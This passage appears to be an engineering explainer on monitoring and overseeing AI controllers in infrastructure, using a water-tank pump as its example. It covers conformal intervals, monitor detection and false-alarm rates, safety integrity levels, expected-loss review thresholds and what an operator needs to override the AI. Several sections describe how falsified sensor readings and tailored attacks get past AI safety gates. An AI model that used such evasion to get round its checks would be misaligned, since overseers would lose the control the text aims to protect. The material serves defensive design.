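A spread of 20 m³ between models suggests trouble but doesn't give the likely size of the error. Conformal prediction provides an interval with a stated probability of containing the true value, whatever model produced the forecast. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, set out the standard procedure. Suppose the tank's AI forecasts the water level at the end of each cycle, and the utility wants an interval that is right 95% of the time:

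1. Engineers set aside 999 past forecasts that played no part in training.
2. They calculate the size of each error and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. They take the 950th error, which is, say, 0.04 m.
4. They add and subtract this amount from every new forecast. A forecast of 4.60 m becomes an interval from 4.56 m to 4.64 m.

The guarantee assumes that the new data point is exchangeable with the calibration data, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 errors is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It is no larger than 0.04 m at 950 of those ranks, so the interval contains the true level with 95% probability.

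Before the pump acts, a monitor can flag any forecast whose interval extends beyond a safety limit. It can also wait for the outcome and flag errors above the threshold. *Plug-and-Play Physics-informed Learning using Uncertainty Quantified Port-Hamiltonian Models* (2025) does this for a model that predicts the motion of a spring, and switches to a physics-based model when the error is too large. One miss is weak evidence, since a healthy forecaster at the tank would miss about 14 times a day. Three misses in a row would be much stronger evidence, since a healthy forecaster has a 1 in 8,000 chance of missing three given forecasts in a row if misses are independent.

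The 95% is an average over all conditions. If 5% of cycles are unusual, the intervals could be right in 97.5% of ordinary cycles but only 47.5% of unusual ones and still average 95%. The guarantee can hold overall while failing during a heatwave or a large fire, when the operator needs it most.

### How drift breaks the guarantee

When the housing estate opens, the pattern of demand changes, so the new errors are no longer exchangeable with the calibration errors. If errors that follow a bell curve double in size, a 95% interval will contain only about 67% of outcomes, even though it will look the same as before.

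Gibbs and Candès adjust the interval after every outcome, using the rule

*α*(next) = *α*(now) + *γ* × (target miss rate − *miss*)

where *miss* is 1 if the last interval failed to contain the true value and 0 if it succeeded. The method uses *α* as the miss rate when it picks the error threshold, so a lower *α* gives a wider interval. With a target of 0.05 and a step size *γ* of 0.005, a miss lowers *α* by 0.00475 and a success raises it by 0.00025. One miss therefore cancels 19 successes, which pushes the miss rate towards 1 in 20.

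This restores the average over the long run without any assumption about the data. If *α* starts at 0.05, the miss rate over *T* decisions differs from 5% by at most about 191/*T*. For the tank, that limit is 0.2 percentage points over a year, 2.2 points over 30 days and 66 points over a single day. The guarantee is therefore practically worthless for a single day, though typical performance should be much better than the worst case. When Gibbs and Candès forecast share-price volatility, ordinary conformal intervals failed for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while adaptive ones stayed close to their 90% target.

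Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that a tighter long-run guarantee can make the intervals worse at each moment. Even a perfect 95% interval misses more often in some months than in others. At the tank, it would miss 432 times in 30 days on average, give or take about 20. A method that promises a total closer to 432 than chance allows must sometimes make its intervals too wide or too narrow to correct the count. Gui and colleagues show that this distortion is avoidable only if the permitted deviation in the miss rate shrinks no faster than 1/√*T*. The fixed-step rule above is stricter, so its intervals keep fluctuating even when nothing in the plant has changed.

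Adaptive methods also react slowly. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) speeds them up by correcting past predictions as new data arrive, and reports intervals up to about 30% narrower than existing methods produce. All of these methods require observed outcomes. The tank provides one every five minutes, but when a model predicts transformer failures, each outcome may take months to arrive.

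### How much do monitors catch?

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on 2,212 synthetic landing images. The runway detector got 20.2% of the images wrong by a strict standard. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the range the system was designed for, another was the image-property check described above, and the third looked for unusual values inside the neural network. The table gives their results as shares of wrong and correct outputs, and also includes the wastewater test that compares single and segmented runs. Simethy and colleagues ran that test on 187 unsafe actions and 653 safe ones that their simulator had approved.

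| Monitor | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Runway: operating conditions | 23% | 20% |
| Runway: unfamiliar images | 20% | 19% |
| Runway: values inside the network | 20% | 8% |
| Runway: all three together | 48% | 39% |
| Wastewater: single and segmented runs | 50% | 2% |

A monitor that flagged outputs at random would flag the same share of wrong outputs as of correct ones, and the first two runway monitors did barely better than that. However, they are designed to flag unsuitable conditions rather than errors, and a detector may still work outside its intended range. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good outputs for use in safety-critical systems.

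The image check did much better on images the researchers had deliberately degraded. Under the heaviest noise, the detector was wrong 82% of the time and the check caught every error, but only by flagging every image. The monitor inside the network caught 6% of those errors. The wastewater test caught 93 of 187 unsafe approvals when the simulator looked 16 steps ahead, but 0 of 194 at 24 steps. A utility should therefore test a monitor on the exact task it will perform.

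### Why most alarms are false

Even a much better monitor produces mostly false alarms when bad decisions are rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the tank AI's decisions is bad, and a monitor catches 95% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. Among 288 decisions a day:

- 0.288 are bad, and the monitor catches 0.27 of them.
- 287.7 are good, and the monitor flags 5.75 of them.

Each site would produce about 6 alarms a day, of which about 1 in 22 would be real. Across all 40 sites, the control room would receive 241 alarms a day, or one every 6 minutes, and about 11 would be real. The monitors would still miss about four bad decisions a week.

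Catching more bad decisions would hardly make the alarms more reliable. Even if the monitor caught every bad decision, only 1 alarm in 21 would be real. Reducing the share of good decisions it wrongly flags from 2% to 0.2% would make about 1 in 3 real. An operator could also use two such monitors and raise an alarm only when both flag a decision. If their mistakes were independent, about 7 in 10 alarms would be real, but the share of bad decisions caught would fall from 95% to 90%. The best compromise depends on how much harm missed bad decisions and false alarms each cause.

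Test results can hide this problem because test data usually contain far more faults than a real plant does. In a widely used dataset from the SWaT water-treatment testbed, about 12% of the test points were under attack, according to *SRLR* (2025). At that rate, 87% of the tank monitor's alarms would be real, compared with under 5% in service. The wastewater test has the same weakness, because more than a fifth of its actions were unsafe. Of its 109 alarms, 93 were correct, but only about 1 in 50 would be if 1 in 1,000 actions were unsafe.

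*Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026), a survey of 68 studies, warns that standard metrics often misrepresent performance when faults are rare. CISA advises operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives. A buyer should ask a vendor how many alarms to expect per day and what share will be real, because an accuracy figure alone doesn't show either.

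### Confident errors and slow drift

Some errors give no warning. After a crew fits a larger pump at the tank, the level, time of day and demand still look familiar, and every model in an ensemble gives the speed that was right for the old pump. Checks on the inputs and on the models' confidence would find nothing unusual. A comparison with the measured flow would reveal the problem, but only after the pump had run. Attackers can also cause confident errors deliberately. Nesti and colleagues note that imperceptibly small changes to an input can make a neural network give a wrong answer with very high confidence.

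Slow drift can pass every check that compares one reading with the last. If the level sensor reads 1 mm lower each day, no rate check will trigger, but after 250 days the true level will be 0.25 m above the reading, which is the entire margin between the gate's switch point and the top of the safe range. A monitor that recalibrates on recent data can make this worse by treating each day's error as normal. Adaptive conformal prediction has a similar weakness because it widens its intervals as the model deteriorates. Engineers should therefore track the interval width over time, keep a fixed reference from when the system was known to work, and regularly check the sensors by hand.

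### When the AI and its monitor share bad data

A faulty or manipulated sensor can mislead both the AI and its monitor. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) measured this on a simulated local power grid with 26 solar installations. In each test, an operator received a request to let some installations export more power, which could raise the voltage above its limit. A gate predicted the resulting voltage from the same data the proposer would use. With accurate data, the gate approved 3% of unsafe requests and rejected 3% of safe ones. When an attacker falsified the installations' readings, the gate approved 95% of unsafe requests, despite including standard statistical tests for bad data.

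Xia's alternative gate also reads four customer meters through a separate channel. It adds the predicted voltage rise to each meter's reading and rejects the request if any total exceeds the limit. As a further test, it can apply part of the change and compare the grid's response with the prediction. Under the same attack, this gate approved 3.1% of unsafe requests. When the data were accurate, it rejected 22% of safe requests, but Xia had chosen requests close to the limit, so the rate would probably be lower in ordinary operation.

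Widening the safety margin did not make up for the lack of independent data. With a 1% margin, the original gate still approved 22% of unsafe requests under attack, and it rejected every safe one.

How the gate used the meters mattered as much as having them. When it only checked whether the meters agreed with the existing estimate of the grid's state, it approved 58% of unsafe requests, because a false estimate could differ from the readings by no more than the meters' normal error. Blending the readings into the estimate still left much of the falsified data's influence. The gate worked best when it replaced the suspect value with the independent reading in the safety calculation.

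Attacks designed against the new gate still got 20% of unsafe requests through. The gate also approved 12% of unsafe requests when the utility's records assigned a solar installation to the wrong one of the grid's three phases, partly because the meters relied on the same records. A sensor therefore provides an independent check only if the records and communications it relies on are also independent.

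A monitor needs independent data, however good its algorithms are. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves this for mobile networks, where many measurements come from users' phones. If an attacker controls enough of the measurements, a safe state and an unsafe one can produce identical readings. Any monitor that sees only those readings must then either interrupt safe operation or miss the danger. Authentication does not solve this, because it confirms who sent a reading, not whether it is true. In Al-Eryani's example network, three measurements that the attacker could not control raised the number of corrupted channels the monitor could tolerate from two to six.

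The monitor only needs to determine which side of the safety limit the network is on, not reconstruct its whole state, so independent sensing is cheaper than duplicating every instrument. At the water tank, a separate float switch at 4.80 m, wired directly to the gate, would be enough to detect a dangerously high level. It could not measure the level or check the AI's forecasts, but it would still work if the main sensor stuck at 3.5 m or an intruder falsified the sensor's readings. A second switch near the bottom would do the same for the lower limit.

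## How is the risk of one decision measured, and where is the threshold set?

When a monitor flags a suspicious pump speed, the choice to block it, send it to a person or let it through depends on how likely it is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) defines risk as the combination of the two. Tolerable risk is the level people accept in a given context.

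### Layers of protection

The process industries have long put numbers on such risks, and one of their best-studied cases closely resembles the water tank. In December 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in England overfilled for about 26 minutes before the vapour ignited and exploded. British regulators later asked similar depots to work out how much overfill protection they needed, using layer of protection analysis (LOPA). For the water tank, the method would go like this:

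1. The analyst estimates how often the tank would overflow with no protection. Say the AI would cause this about once a year.
2. The analyst lists the independent layers that could prevent it and gives each a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it doesn't work when needed. An operator responding to a separate high-level alarm might fail 1 time in 10.
3. Multiplying the two gives 0.1 overflows a year.
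4. The utility compares this with its target. If it accepts one overflow in 500 years, or 0.002 a year, it needs another layer with a PFD of at most 0.002/0.1 = 0.02.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts reliability requirements for safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). It defines the levels by probability of failure on demand (PFD) for functions that rarely have to act, and by hourly failure rate for those that work continuously.

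| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The gate would be the tank's extra layer, so it has to meet SIL 1. If the high-level alarm uses the same sensor as the AI, the utility can't count the alarm, and the gate has to meet SIL 2 instead.

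*A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) reports that double counting of this kind was common in the depots' studies. Some studies took credit for an alarm on the very gauge whose failure started the accident. Two layers might also share a valve, or rely on one operator to notice both problems. Several studies assumed that operators make a mistake only 1 time in 1,000, which specialists at the British safety regulator consider a very low rate that needs strong evidence. One engineer did not know where his company's error rates came from, only that it had always used them. *Buncefield UK Fire and Explosion*, which compares 15 such studies, also found that analysts interpreted the method very differently. A LOPA result is probably best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

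### Why learned models fit badly

Valves and relays mostly fail at random, so engineers can test many of them and count the failures. Software fails systematically, so the same conditions produce the same fault until somebody changes the design. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) explains that developers therefore reach a SIL for software by using more rigorous methods for each higher level, including formal verification and comprehensive testing, rather than by measuring a failure rate. Many of these methods don't transfer to machine learning, because a model's designers determine how it learns but not what it learns.

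A model's accuracy can't substitute for an hourly failure rate, because accuracy measures errors per output. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on railways, mixes the two units when it contrasts the 80–99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for with the hourly rates above, though the gap it describes is real. If 99.9% of the tank AI's decisions are good and it makes 12 an hour, it makes 0.012 bad decisions an hour. If 1 in 100 of those would cause an overflow, the overflow rate is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ an hour, or about one a year, which is 12 times the SIL 1 limit.

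The process-industry standard also limits how low a dangerous failure rate a company may claim for any ordinary control system. Chambers and Pearson give the limit as 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or about one in 11 years, for the sensor, the logic and the valve together. A conventional controller at that limit, with the same independent alarm, would overfill the tank about once in 114 years. To meet the target, the utility would need a further layer with a PFD of 0.23, a requirement too weak to have a SIL.

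Some engineers treat a model's errors as random failures. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) enters them into a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into an accident, for an emergency braking system that looks for a sign in a series of images. Suppose the detector misses the sign in 10% of images and has to find it in at least one of three. If the misses are independent, the system fails 1 time in 1,000. If they always occur together, for example because glare hides the sign in all three images, it fails 1 time in 10, as often as it would with a single image. The paper treats this consistent failure as the worst case. Similarly, after a crew fits a larger pump at the tank, the AI makes one error after another.

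### What the new standards propose

ISO/IEC's report classifies AI by its use and technology. The usage levels run from A, for AI inside a safety function, to D, for AI that cannot affect one. The tank's AI would be at level C because it is outside the gate but its mistakes affect how often the gate has to act. The technology classes depend on what engineers can demonstrate. Existing safety standards are enough for class I, class II needs additional methods, and no adequate set of methods is known for class III.

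IEC 61508 is about to adopt these classes. Voting closed on 13 November 2026 on its first new edition since 2010, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The draft that BSI, the British standards body, opened for comment covers class I, and covers class II if developers meet the extra requirements of a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Class III software gets no SIL, although the hardware it runs on can have one.

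The specification is unfinished, and comments on the draft of its third part closed only in April 2026. Its planned scope, as listed in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, includes non-AI safety functions that protect an AI system. The tank uses this arrangement, which is by far the easiest to certify today because the gate has to meet the SIL and the AI can stay outside the safety function.

### Splitting the expected loss

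A SIL applies to a piece of equipment over its working life. It doesn't tell an operator how much one pump decision puts at stake. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose a formula for this:

expected loss = *P*(*F*) × *P*(*H*|*F*, *A*) × *E*[*S*|*H*]

*P*(*F*) is the probability that the AI's output is wrong. *P*(*H*|*F*, *A*) is the probability that a wrong output leads to harm at automation level *A*, which runs from 0 to 1. *E*[*S*|*H*] is the average cost of the harm when it happens. For the tank, suppose that 1 decision in 1,000 is bad, that 1 bad decision in 100 causes harm if nothing stops it, and that the average harm costs $200,000. Suppose too that the gate prevents nine harms in ten and misses the rest, perhaps because of a faulty sensor:

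- Without the gate: 0.001 × 0.01 × $200,000 = $2.00 per decision
- With the gate: 0.001 × 0.001 × $200,000 = $0.20 per decision

The difference is $1.80 per decision, and the AI makes 105,120 decisions a year at each site, so the gate is worth about $189,000 per site per year.

Srivastava and Sah call their framework Bayesian, though the formula is ordinary probability. The formula follows from three assumptions: losses come only from harm, harm comes only from wrong outputs, and the automation level does not change how often the AI is wrong. They concede that the third assumption may fail, because a company that automates heavily may also test differently. Operators who no longer look at pump speeds may also take longer to notice drift.

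They also prove that the middle term equals the probability that the system acts on a wrong output, which a company can measure from its logs. The proof assumes that every wrong output causes harm once the system acts on it. At the tank, 99 in 100 such outputs cause no harm, so the utility would have to estimate the harmful share separately, for example by replaying bad decisions in a simulator.

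The automation level is harder to defend. It is the highest of three scores, which measure who decides, how hard it is to override the system and how slowly failures come to light. An AI that decides by itself scores 1 on the first, so its level is 1 whether or not anyone can stop it. Srivastava and Sah's main example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 when new software reactivated old code. They describe the trading as fully autonomous but set its level at about 0.9, although their rule would make it 1.

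Their estimates for that case are mostly assumptions. They put the maximum loss at $500 million and the chance of harm after a failure at 0.9, then solve for the *P*(*F*) that reproduces the actual loss and get 0.98. One accident can't show that a failure was nearly certain beforehand. They also report that better oversight would have cut the expected loss by 83%, but that figure follows from their assumption that oversight lowers the chance of harm from 0.9 to 0.15. A second example, on credit applications, uses invented figures throughout. Srivastava and Sah leave empirical testing to later work, which they think would need more than 500 incidents, as well as records of failures that someone caught in time.

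They conclude that highly automated companies should move money from improving models to controlling them. This doesn't follow from their formula, because its terms multiply, so halving either probability halves the loss. In their own Knight Capital figures, better testing reduces the expected loss to $45 million and better oversight only to $74 million. The choice depends on which reduction is cheaper. For the tank, it is probably the gate, since a float switch costs little and a tenfold improvement in an already good model may not be achievable.

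### When a review pays

The same arithmetic gives a threshold for human review. Suppose a review costs $20, including the delay, and prevents 70% of harms. It saves 0.7 × $200,000 = $140,000 for each harm that would otherwise have happened, so it pays when

probability of harm > 20/140,000 = 1 in 7,000

An average decision at the tank is far below this, but one that the monitor has flagged may not be, since about 1 in 22 of the monitor's alarms is real.

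| Decision | Probability of harm | Average saving from a $20 review |
|---|---|---|
| Any, without the gate | 1 in 100,000 | $1.40 |
| Any, with the gate | 1 in 1,000,000 | $0.14 |
| Flagged, without the gate | about 1 in 2,200 | $64 |
| Flagged, with the gate | about 1 in 22,000 | $6 |

Checking the alarms is therefore worth the money only at a site without a gate, assuming a gate works as well on flagged decisions as on others. A monitor with a tenth of the false alarms would make checking worthwhile at a site with a gate too, because a review would then save about $45. The threshold also changes with its inputs. For example, if reviewers prevent only 35% of harms, they should review only decisions with a risk above 1 in 3,500.

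The utility needs a ceiling on risk as well as a cost threshold. Its target was one overflow in 500 years, but with the gate the tank would still overflow about once in 9.5 years, and reviewing every decision would always cost more than it saved. The utility has to meet the target whatever the cost comparison suggests, in this case with a better gate or a second layer of protection. Below the ceiling, the cost test shows which further precautions are worth buying. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prescribes no level of risk tolerance, so each organisation using it has to choose its own ceiling.

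### One score or several gates

Nobody knows the probability of harm for each decision, so designers often combine several warning signs into a score. They weight each sign, add up the results and refuse the action if the total reaches a threshold. The alternative is to require the action to pass every one of a set of separate gates.

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) argues for separate gates instead of one combined score. It criticizes an introductory example in a software vendor's documentation that quarantines a message when a weighted sum of three probabilities reaches 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be asking for someone's password, but shows neither of the other two signs, scores only 0.38 and gets through.

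Suppose the tank's gate used weights of 0.45 for a stuck level sensor, 0.30 for an unusual demand forecast and 0.25 for an overdue pump inspection, with the same threshold of 0.6. A stuck sensor alone would score 0.45, which is below the threshold, so the AI would keep control of a pump it could not safely run. The normal forecast and up-to-date inspection would keep the total low, even though neither makes it safe to run the pump with a stuck sensor.

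Zabolotnii considers signs that are either present or absent, and proves that if each sometimes occurs alone, the score makes the same decision as the gates in every case only when its threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. Any one sign is then enough to refuse the action, as it is with gates. If the threshold is above some weight, an action with only that sign passes the score but fails its gate. For the tank, the threshold would have to be 0.25 or less, and the weights would then have no effect on the decision.

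Zabolotnii also tested both methods on 174 file changes of the kind an AI coding agent might propose, half of them harmful. With the vendor's weights and threshold, the score let through 80 of the 87 harmful changes. The gates let through 7, and none after he improved their detectors on the same cases. A score with a low enough threshold matched the gates exactly, both before and after the improvement.

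Both the gates and the retuned score did much worse on 124 new cases written by another company's AI model, which had not seen the gates. Both let through 35 of 79 harmful changes. Some of these changes contained only dummy passwords or were outside what the detectors were meant to cover, but 16 of the remaining 62 still got through. Combining the checks differently cannot catch a change that none of them detects, such as a larger pump on the tank.

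Scores also have an advantage over gates, because gates don't measure how close each check came to failing, and several moderate problems can add up to a serious one. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), a proposal from the AI lab at the bank Santander, uses both to decide which jobs to automate. A job must score below 0.70 on each of four risks, and the weighted average must also be below 0.60. A job that scores 0.65 on all four passes every gate but fails on the average, so a person has to supervise the AI. The lab's own staff set the weights through discussion, and no results yet show that the procedure leads to better decisions.

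False refusals also add up across gates. Ten independent gates that each wrongly refuse 1% of good decisions would together refuse almost 10% of them, or about 28 a day at the tank. After each refusal, the fallback controls the pump, and Zabolotnii acknowledges that refusing to act can cause harm through downtime or denied service.

Gates and scores can be combined if the score can only add caution. The tank's gates would enforce the limits that nothing may override, such as the switch point and a working sensor. A score would then send decisions for review if they passed every gate but had several minor warning signs. Zabolotnii's design allows this, since its scores can route a decision but never override a failed gate. The expected-loss formula also prevents good marks from offsetting a serious fault. A stuck sensor raises the probability of harm itself, perhaps to 1 in 2, and good marks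 elsewhere don't bring it back below 1 in 7,000. But this requires a probability estimate that reflects the fault, which a sum of arbitrary weights does not provide.

### Decisions that nobody can undo

Two actions that do the same damage can deserve different thresholds if one is easier to reverse. An operator can correct an AI's wrong pump speed in the next cycle, but if the AI releases undertreated water into the mains, people may drink it before anyone notices.

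Suppose either mistake would cost $200,000 if uncorrected, but operators correct 9 out of 10 wrong pump speeds before they do damage. A review of the pump speed is then worth its cost when the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 700. A water release can't be reversed, so every mistaken release does damage and the threshold is 1 in 7,000. The utility should therefore be ten times as cautious about the release, even though the worst outcome is the same.

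Designers can also make an action easier to reverse by carrying it out in stages, as Xia's gate for the power grid can. A treatment works could hold water in a tank until a test result arrives. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues check for irreversible losses before the other risks, so that an advantage elsewhere cannot offset them. They are concerned with knowledge that is lost when experienced staff leave. A utility may need years to replace operators who knew how to run a pumping station by hand, whereas it can reverse a pump command within five minutes.

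Sequences of actions are harder to judge than single actions. Srivastava and Sah point out that when an AI agent takes many steps autonomously, failures can compound before anyone detects them. Each step may look reversible when the gate checks it, so the gate has to evaluate the state the whole sequence leads to.

### Catastrophes without data

Expected loss works poorly for disasters that have never happened. Suppose a bad pump decision could, through a chain of other faults, drain the mains and draw in contaminated groundwater, at a cost of $500 million. A chance of 1 in 100 million per decision would add $5 to the expected loss, more than everything else combined, while a chance of 1 in 10 billion would add 5 cents. The 40 sites make about 4.2 million decisions a year, so the disaster would happen about once in 24 years at the higher chance or once in 2,400 years at the lower one. A few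 years without an accident wouldn't show which chance is right. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10 billion would take about 7,000 years without an accident.

Data borrowed from a different setting can mislead. Chambers and Pearson found that studies of fuel depots often took the probability of ignition from a report on blowouts at offshore platforms. Much of the published data also predated Buncefield and did not cover a large, flat cloud of petrol vapour.

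Engineers deal with this by estimating the parts of the accident that they can test. Three independent layers that each fail 1 time in 100 would all fail together 1 time in a million, and a few hundred trials are enough to check each layer. This calculation holds only if the layers fail independently. If a power cut disables all three in 1 of every 1,000 emergencies, they fail together about 1 time in 1,000, and testing each layer separately won't show this. For such disasters, a utility should set a fixed limit and enforce it with separate equipment rather than rely on a cost estimate that one guess can change a hundredfold.

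### Harm to other operators

A utility that calculates its own expected loss will usually leave out other people's. Suppose the overflow costs the water utility $200,000 but also floods a substation, which costs the power company and its customers $800,000. The utility would review decisions with a risk above 1 in 7,000 if it counted only its own loss, but the threshold would fall to 1 in 35,000 if it counted everyone's. It has little financial reason to use the lower threshold unless a contract, a court or a regulator makes it pay for the other losses.

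Operators can also fail together because they bought the same model. Suppose two neighbouring towns supply each other with water in an emergency, and each town's AI fails badly on 1 day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both towns fail on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If both towns use one vendor's model and it misjudges the same heatwaves, they could fail together about every three years. Each town's expected loss per decision may look the same in both cases until it needs its neighbour's water. Neither town can discover the problem from its own records, so the vendor or a regulator would have to compare failures across all the model's users.

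## When do human approval and override work?

The cost test for reviewing pump decisions assumed that a person prevents 70% of the harm. A real operator may do better or much worse, depending on how long they have to decide, what the screen shows, how many other requests are waiting and how the utility divides the work between the operator and the AI.

### Approval, supervision and limits

The tank's operator could approve each pump speed (human in the loop) or supervise the AI and interrupt when necessary (human on the loop). Under what Sharma and Pursiainen call "human in command", the utility might let the AI choose any speed while the level is between 2.5 m and 4.5 m, with nobody reviewing individual decisions, and make it hand over control outside that range.

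Sharma and Pursiainen recommend human approval for restoring service and reconfiguring a network, because mistakes there can cause major harm. They recommend supervision for steady operation and predictive maintenance, and human command for crises. But they point out that stress and too much information make people's judgement worse in a crisis. A utility can partly avoid this by setting the AI's limits before a crisis, though it won't foresee every emergency.

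Approval gives the strongest control but "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput", according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Supervision depends on vigilance, which fades, and people who review only overall performance notice individual harms late. The paper recommends combining these three arrangements according to what is at stake. At the water utility, the AI could set ordinary pump speeds within limits while an operator supervises the 40 sites and looks into alarms, but somebody would have to approve each batch of water before the treatment works releases it.

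### The last time to decide

Approval is only possible if the decision can wait for it. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, a paper whose authors include staff of grid, rail and air traffic operators, describe a way to check this:

last time to decide = deadline − time the action needs to take effect

On a power grid, an overloaded line heats up and expands until automatic protection disconnects it. To prevent the disconnection, an operator has to act early enough for the remedy to take effect first.

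Suppose a water tank will fall to 2.0 m at 18:00 unless a crew starts a standby pump. The crew needs 40 minutes to drive there and 10 minutes to start the pump, so the operator must decide by 17:10. If the AI's recommendation to send the crew arrives at 16:50, the operator has 20 minutes to check the forecast. If it arrives at 17:08, the operator has only two minutes and must either approve it without checking or risk letting the tank fall to 2.0 m.

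Mussi and colleagues describe how long people in other sectors typically have to act. Railway staff have minutes to respond to an accident and up to a few hours to reroute trains around a temporary obstruction. Air traffic supervisors can plan changes to the airspace one or two hours ahead, but they have only minutes to respond to some events.

Reversibility matters as much as time. Supervision is often enough when mistakes are reversible, because an operator can correct them afterwards. The table shows a reasonable starting point.

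| Time left to decide | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds or less | AI acts within limits | Automatic protection acts, within limits that people set and tested beforehand |
| Minutes | AI acts and a person supervises | The plant holds a safe state until a person approves |
| Hours or more | AI acts and a person reviews trends | A person approves, with time for a second opinion |

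Operators can easily hold a batch of treated water in a safe state while a person decides, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. When a system can't be paused, the best remedy is to warn people earlier. For example, some air traffic software predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, which gives controllers time to think.

### What an override needs

An operator who is entitled to override the AI may still be unable to do it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, set out a framework for human oversight that grew out of a 2025 research seminar. To monitor an AI, people need the right information, and they have to notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the ability and authority to act, and an action that is feasible at that moment. For a control room, this comes down to six requirements:

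| The operator needs | How it could be missing at the tank |
|---|---|
| Notice | The alarm is one of 241 that day |
| Understanding | The screen shows the proposed speed but not the level reading behind it |
| Time | The alarm comes one cycle before the tank overflows |
| Authority | Only an engineer who is off duty may switch off the AI |
| A working manual path | The stop button uses the same network connection as the AI, and it is down |
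| Practice | Nobody on the shift has run the pump by hand for two years |

An override fails if any one of the six is missing. A better screen doesn't help an operator whose stop button is dead.

Gaube and colleagues work through an example from air traffic control, where software predicts flight paths, warns of possible collisions and recommends ways to avoid them. A controller can respond to a recommendation in six ways:

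1. Accept it.
2. Override it and rely on the controller's own judgement.
3. Modify it.
4. Check it with a pilot, a supervisor or ground staff.
5. Switch off the function for a while and return to manual procedures.
6. Escalate the problem to technical support, or log it for later analysis.

Controllers and their supervisors may override a recommendation immediately. Supervisors also watch each controller's workload and can split a busy sector of airspace in two. The system logs every action and voice conversation. If the main systems become unusable, many organisations have a basic backup with just enough functions to land every aircraft. Gaube and colleagues write that situations where oversight is infeasible are "almost unheard of" in this field. Their example illustrates how to document oversight but does not measure how often controllers catch the software's mistakes.

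*Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of British air traffic controllers, helps explain why human approval and override work. The controllers' tools are not completely dependable, but the controllers know in which situations each tool goes wrong and how to work around it. They learn this from daily use and from colleagues on their shift. For utilities, the finding suggests that an imperfect AI can still be useful. It also gives them a reason to update the AI less often, because retraining may replace the faults operators know about with new ones they have to learn.

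### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, and when they viewed AI favourably. A utility can reduce that effort. If operators can accept an AI-suggested pump speed with one click but must fill in a form with a written reason to reject it, they will probably accept more bad speeds.

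People can also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment that tested for both mistakes among cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public. Participants identified aircraft in ten scenarios. In most conditions, they then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation could be right or wrong, and the researchers described some advisers as well tested and others as still in training. Because participants answered before seeing the advice, they had their own judgement to compare it with, whereas a control-room operator usually sees the AI's proposal first.

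Most such experiments don't test people at their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. The four that found none all tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Among the nine, the studies that did the same found much weaker bias. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Those workers earn more by finishing quickly, but an operator with a long queue also has a reason to rush, so even experts may approve AI decisions without properly checking them.

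Wrongly rejecting good advice matters more than it seems to, because most of the AI's decisions are good. Suppose an operator catches 70% of the tank AI's bad decisions but also changes 1% of the good ones for no good reason. The result depends on which decisions the operator sees:

- Among 1,000 ordinary decisions, 1 is bad. The operator has a 70% chance of catching it and changes about 10 good ones.
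- Among 1,000 decisions that the monitor has flagged, about 45 are bad. The operator catches 32 and again changes about 10 good ones.

An unnecessary change to a train's route could delay a whole network, while one to a pump's speed usually wastes only a little electricity. Human review therefore helps most when bad decisions are common among those the monitor has selected for review.

Designers can also have the AI show several options instead of a single recommendation. GridOptions, one of the first AI decision aids in a power-grid control room, offers operators several plans for relieving an overloaded line and leaves them in full control, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025). Operators can compare the plans, but the right one may not be on the list.

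### Alarm overload

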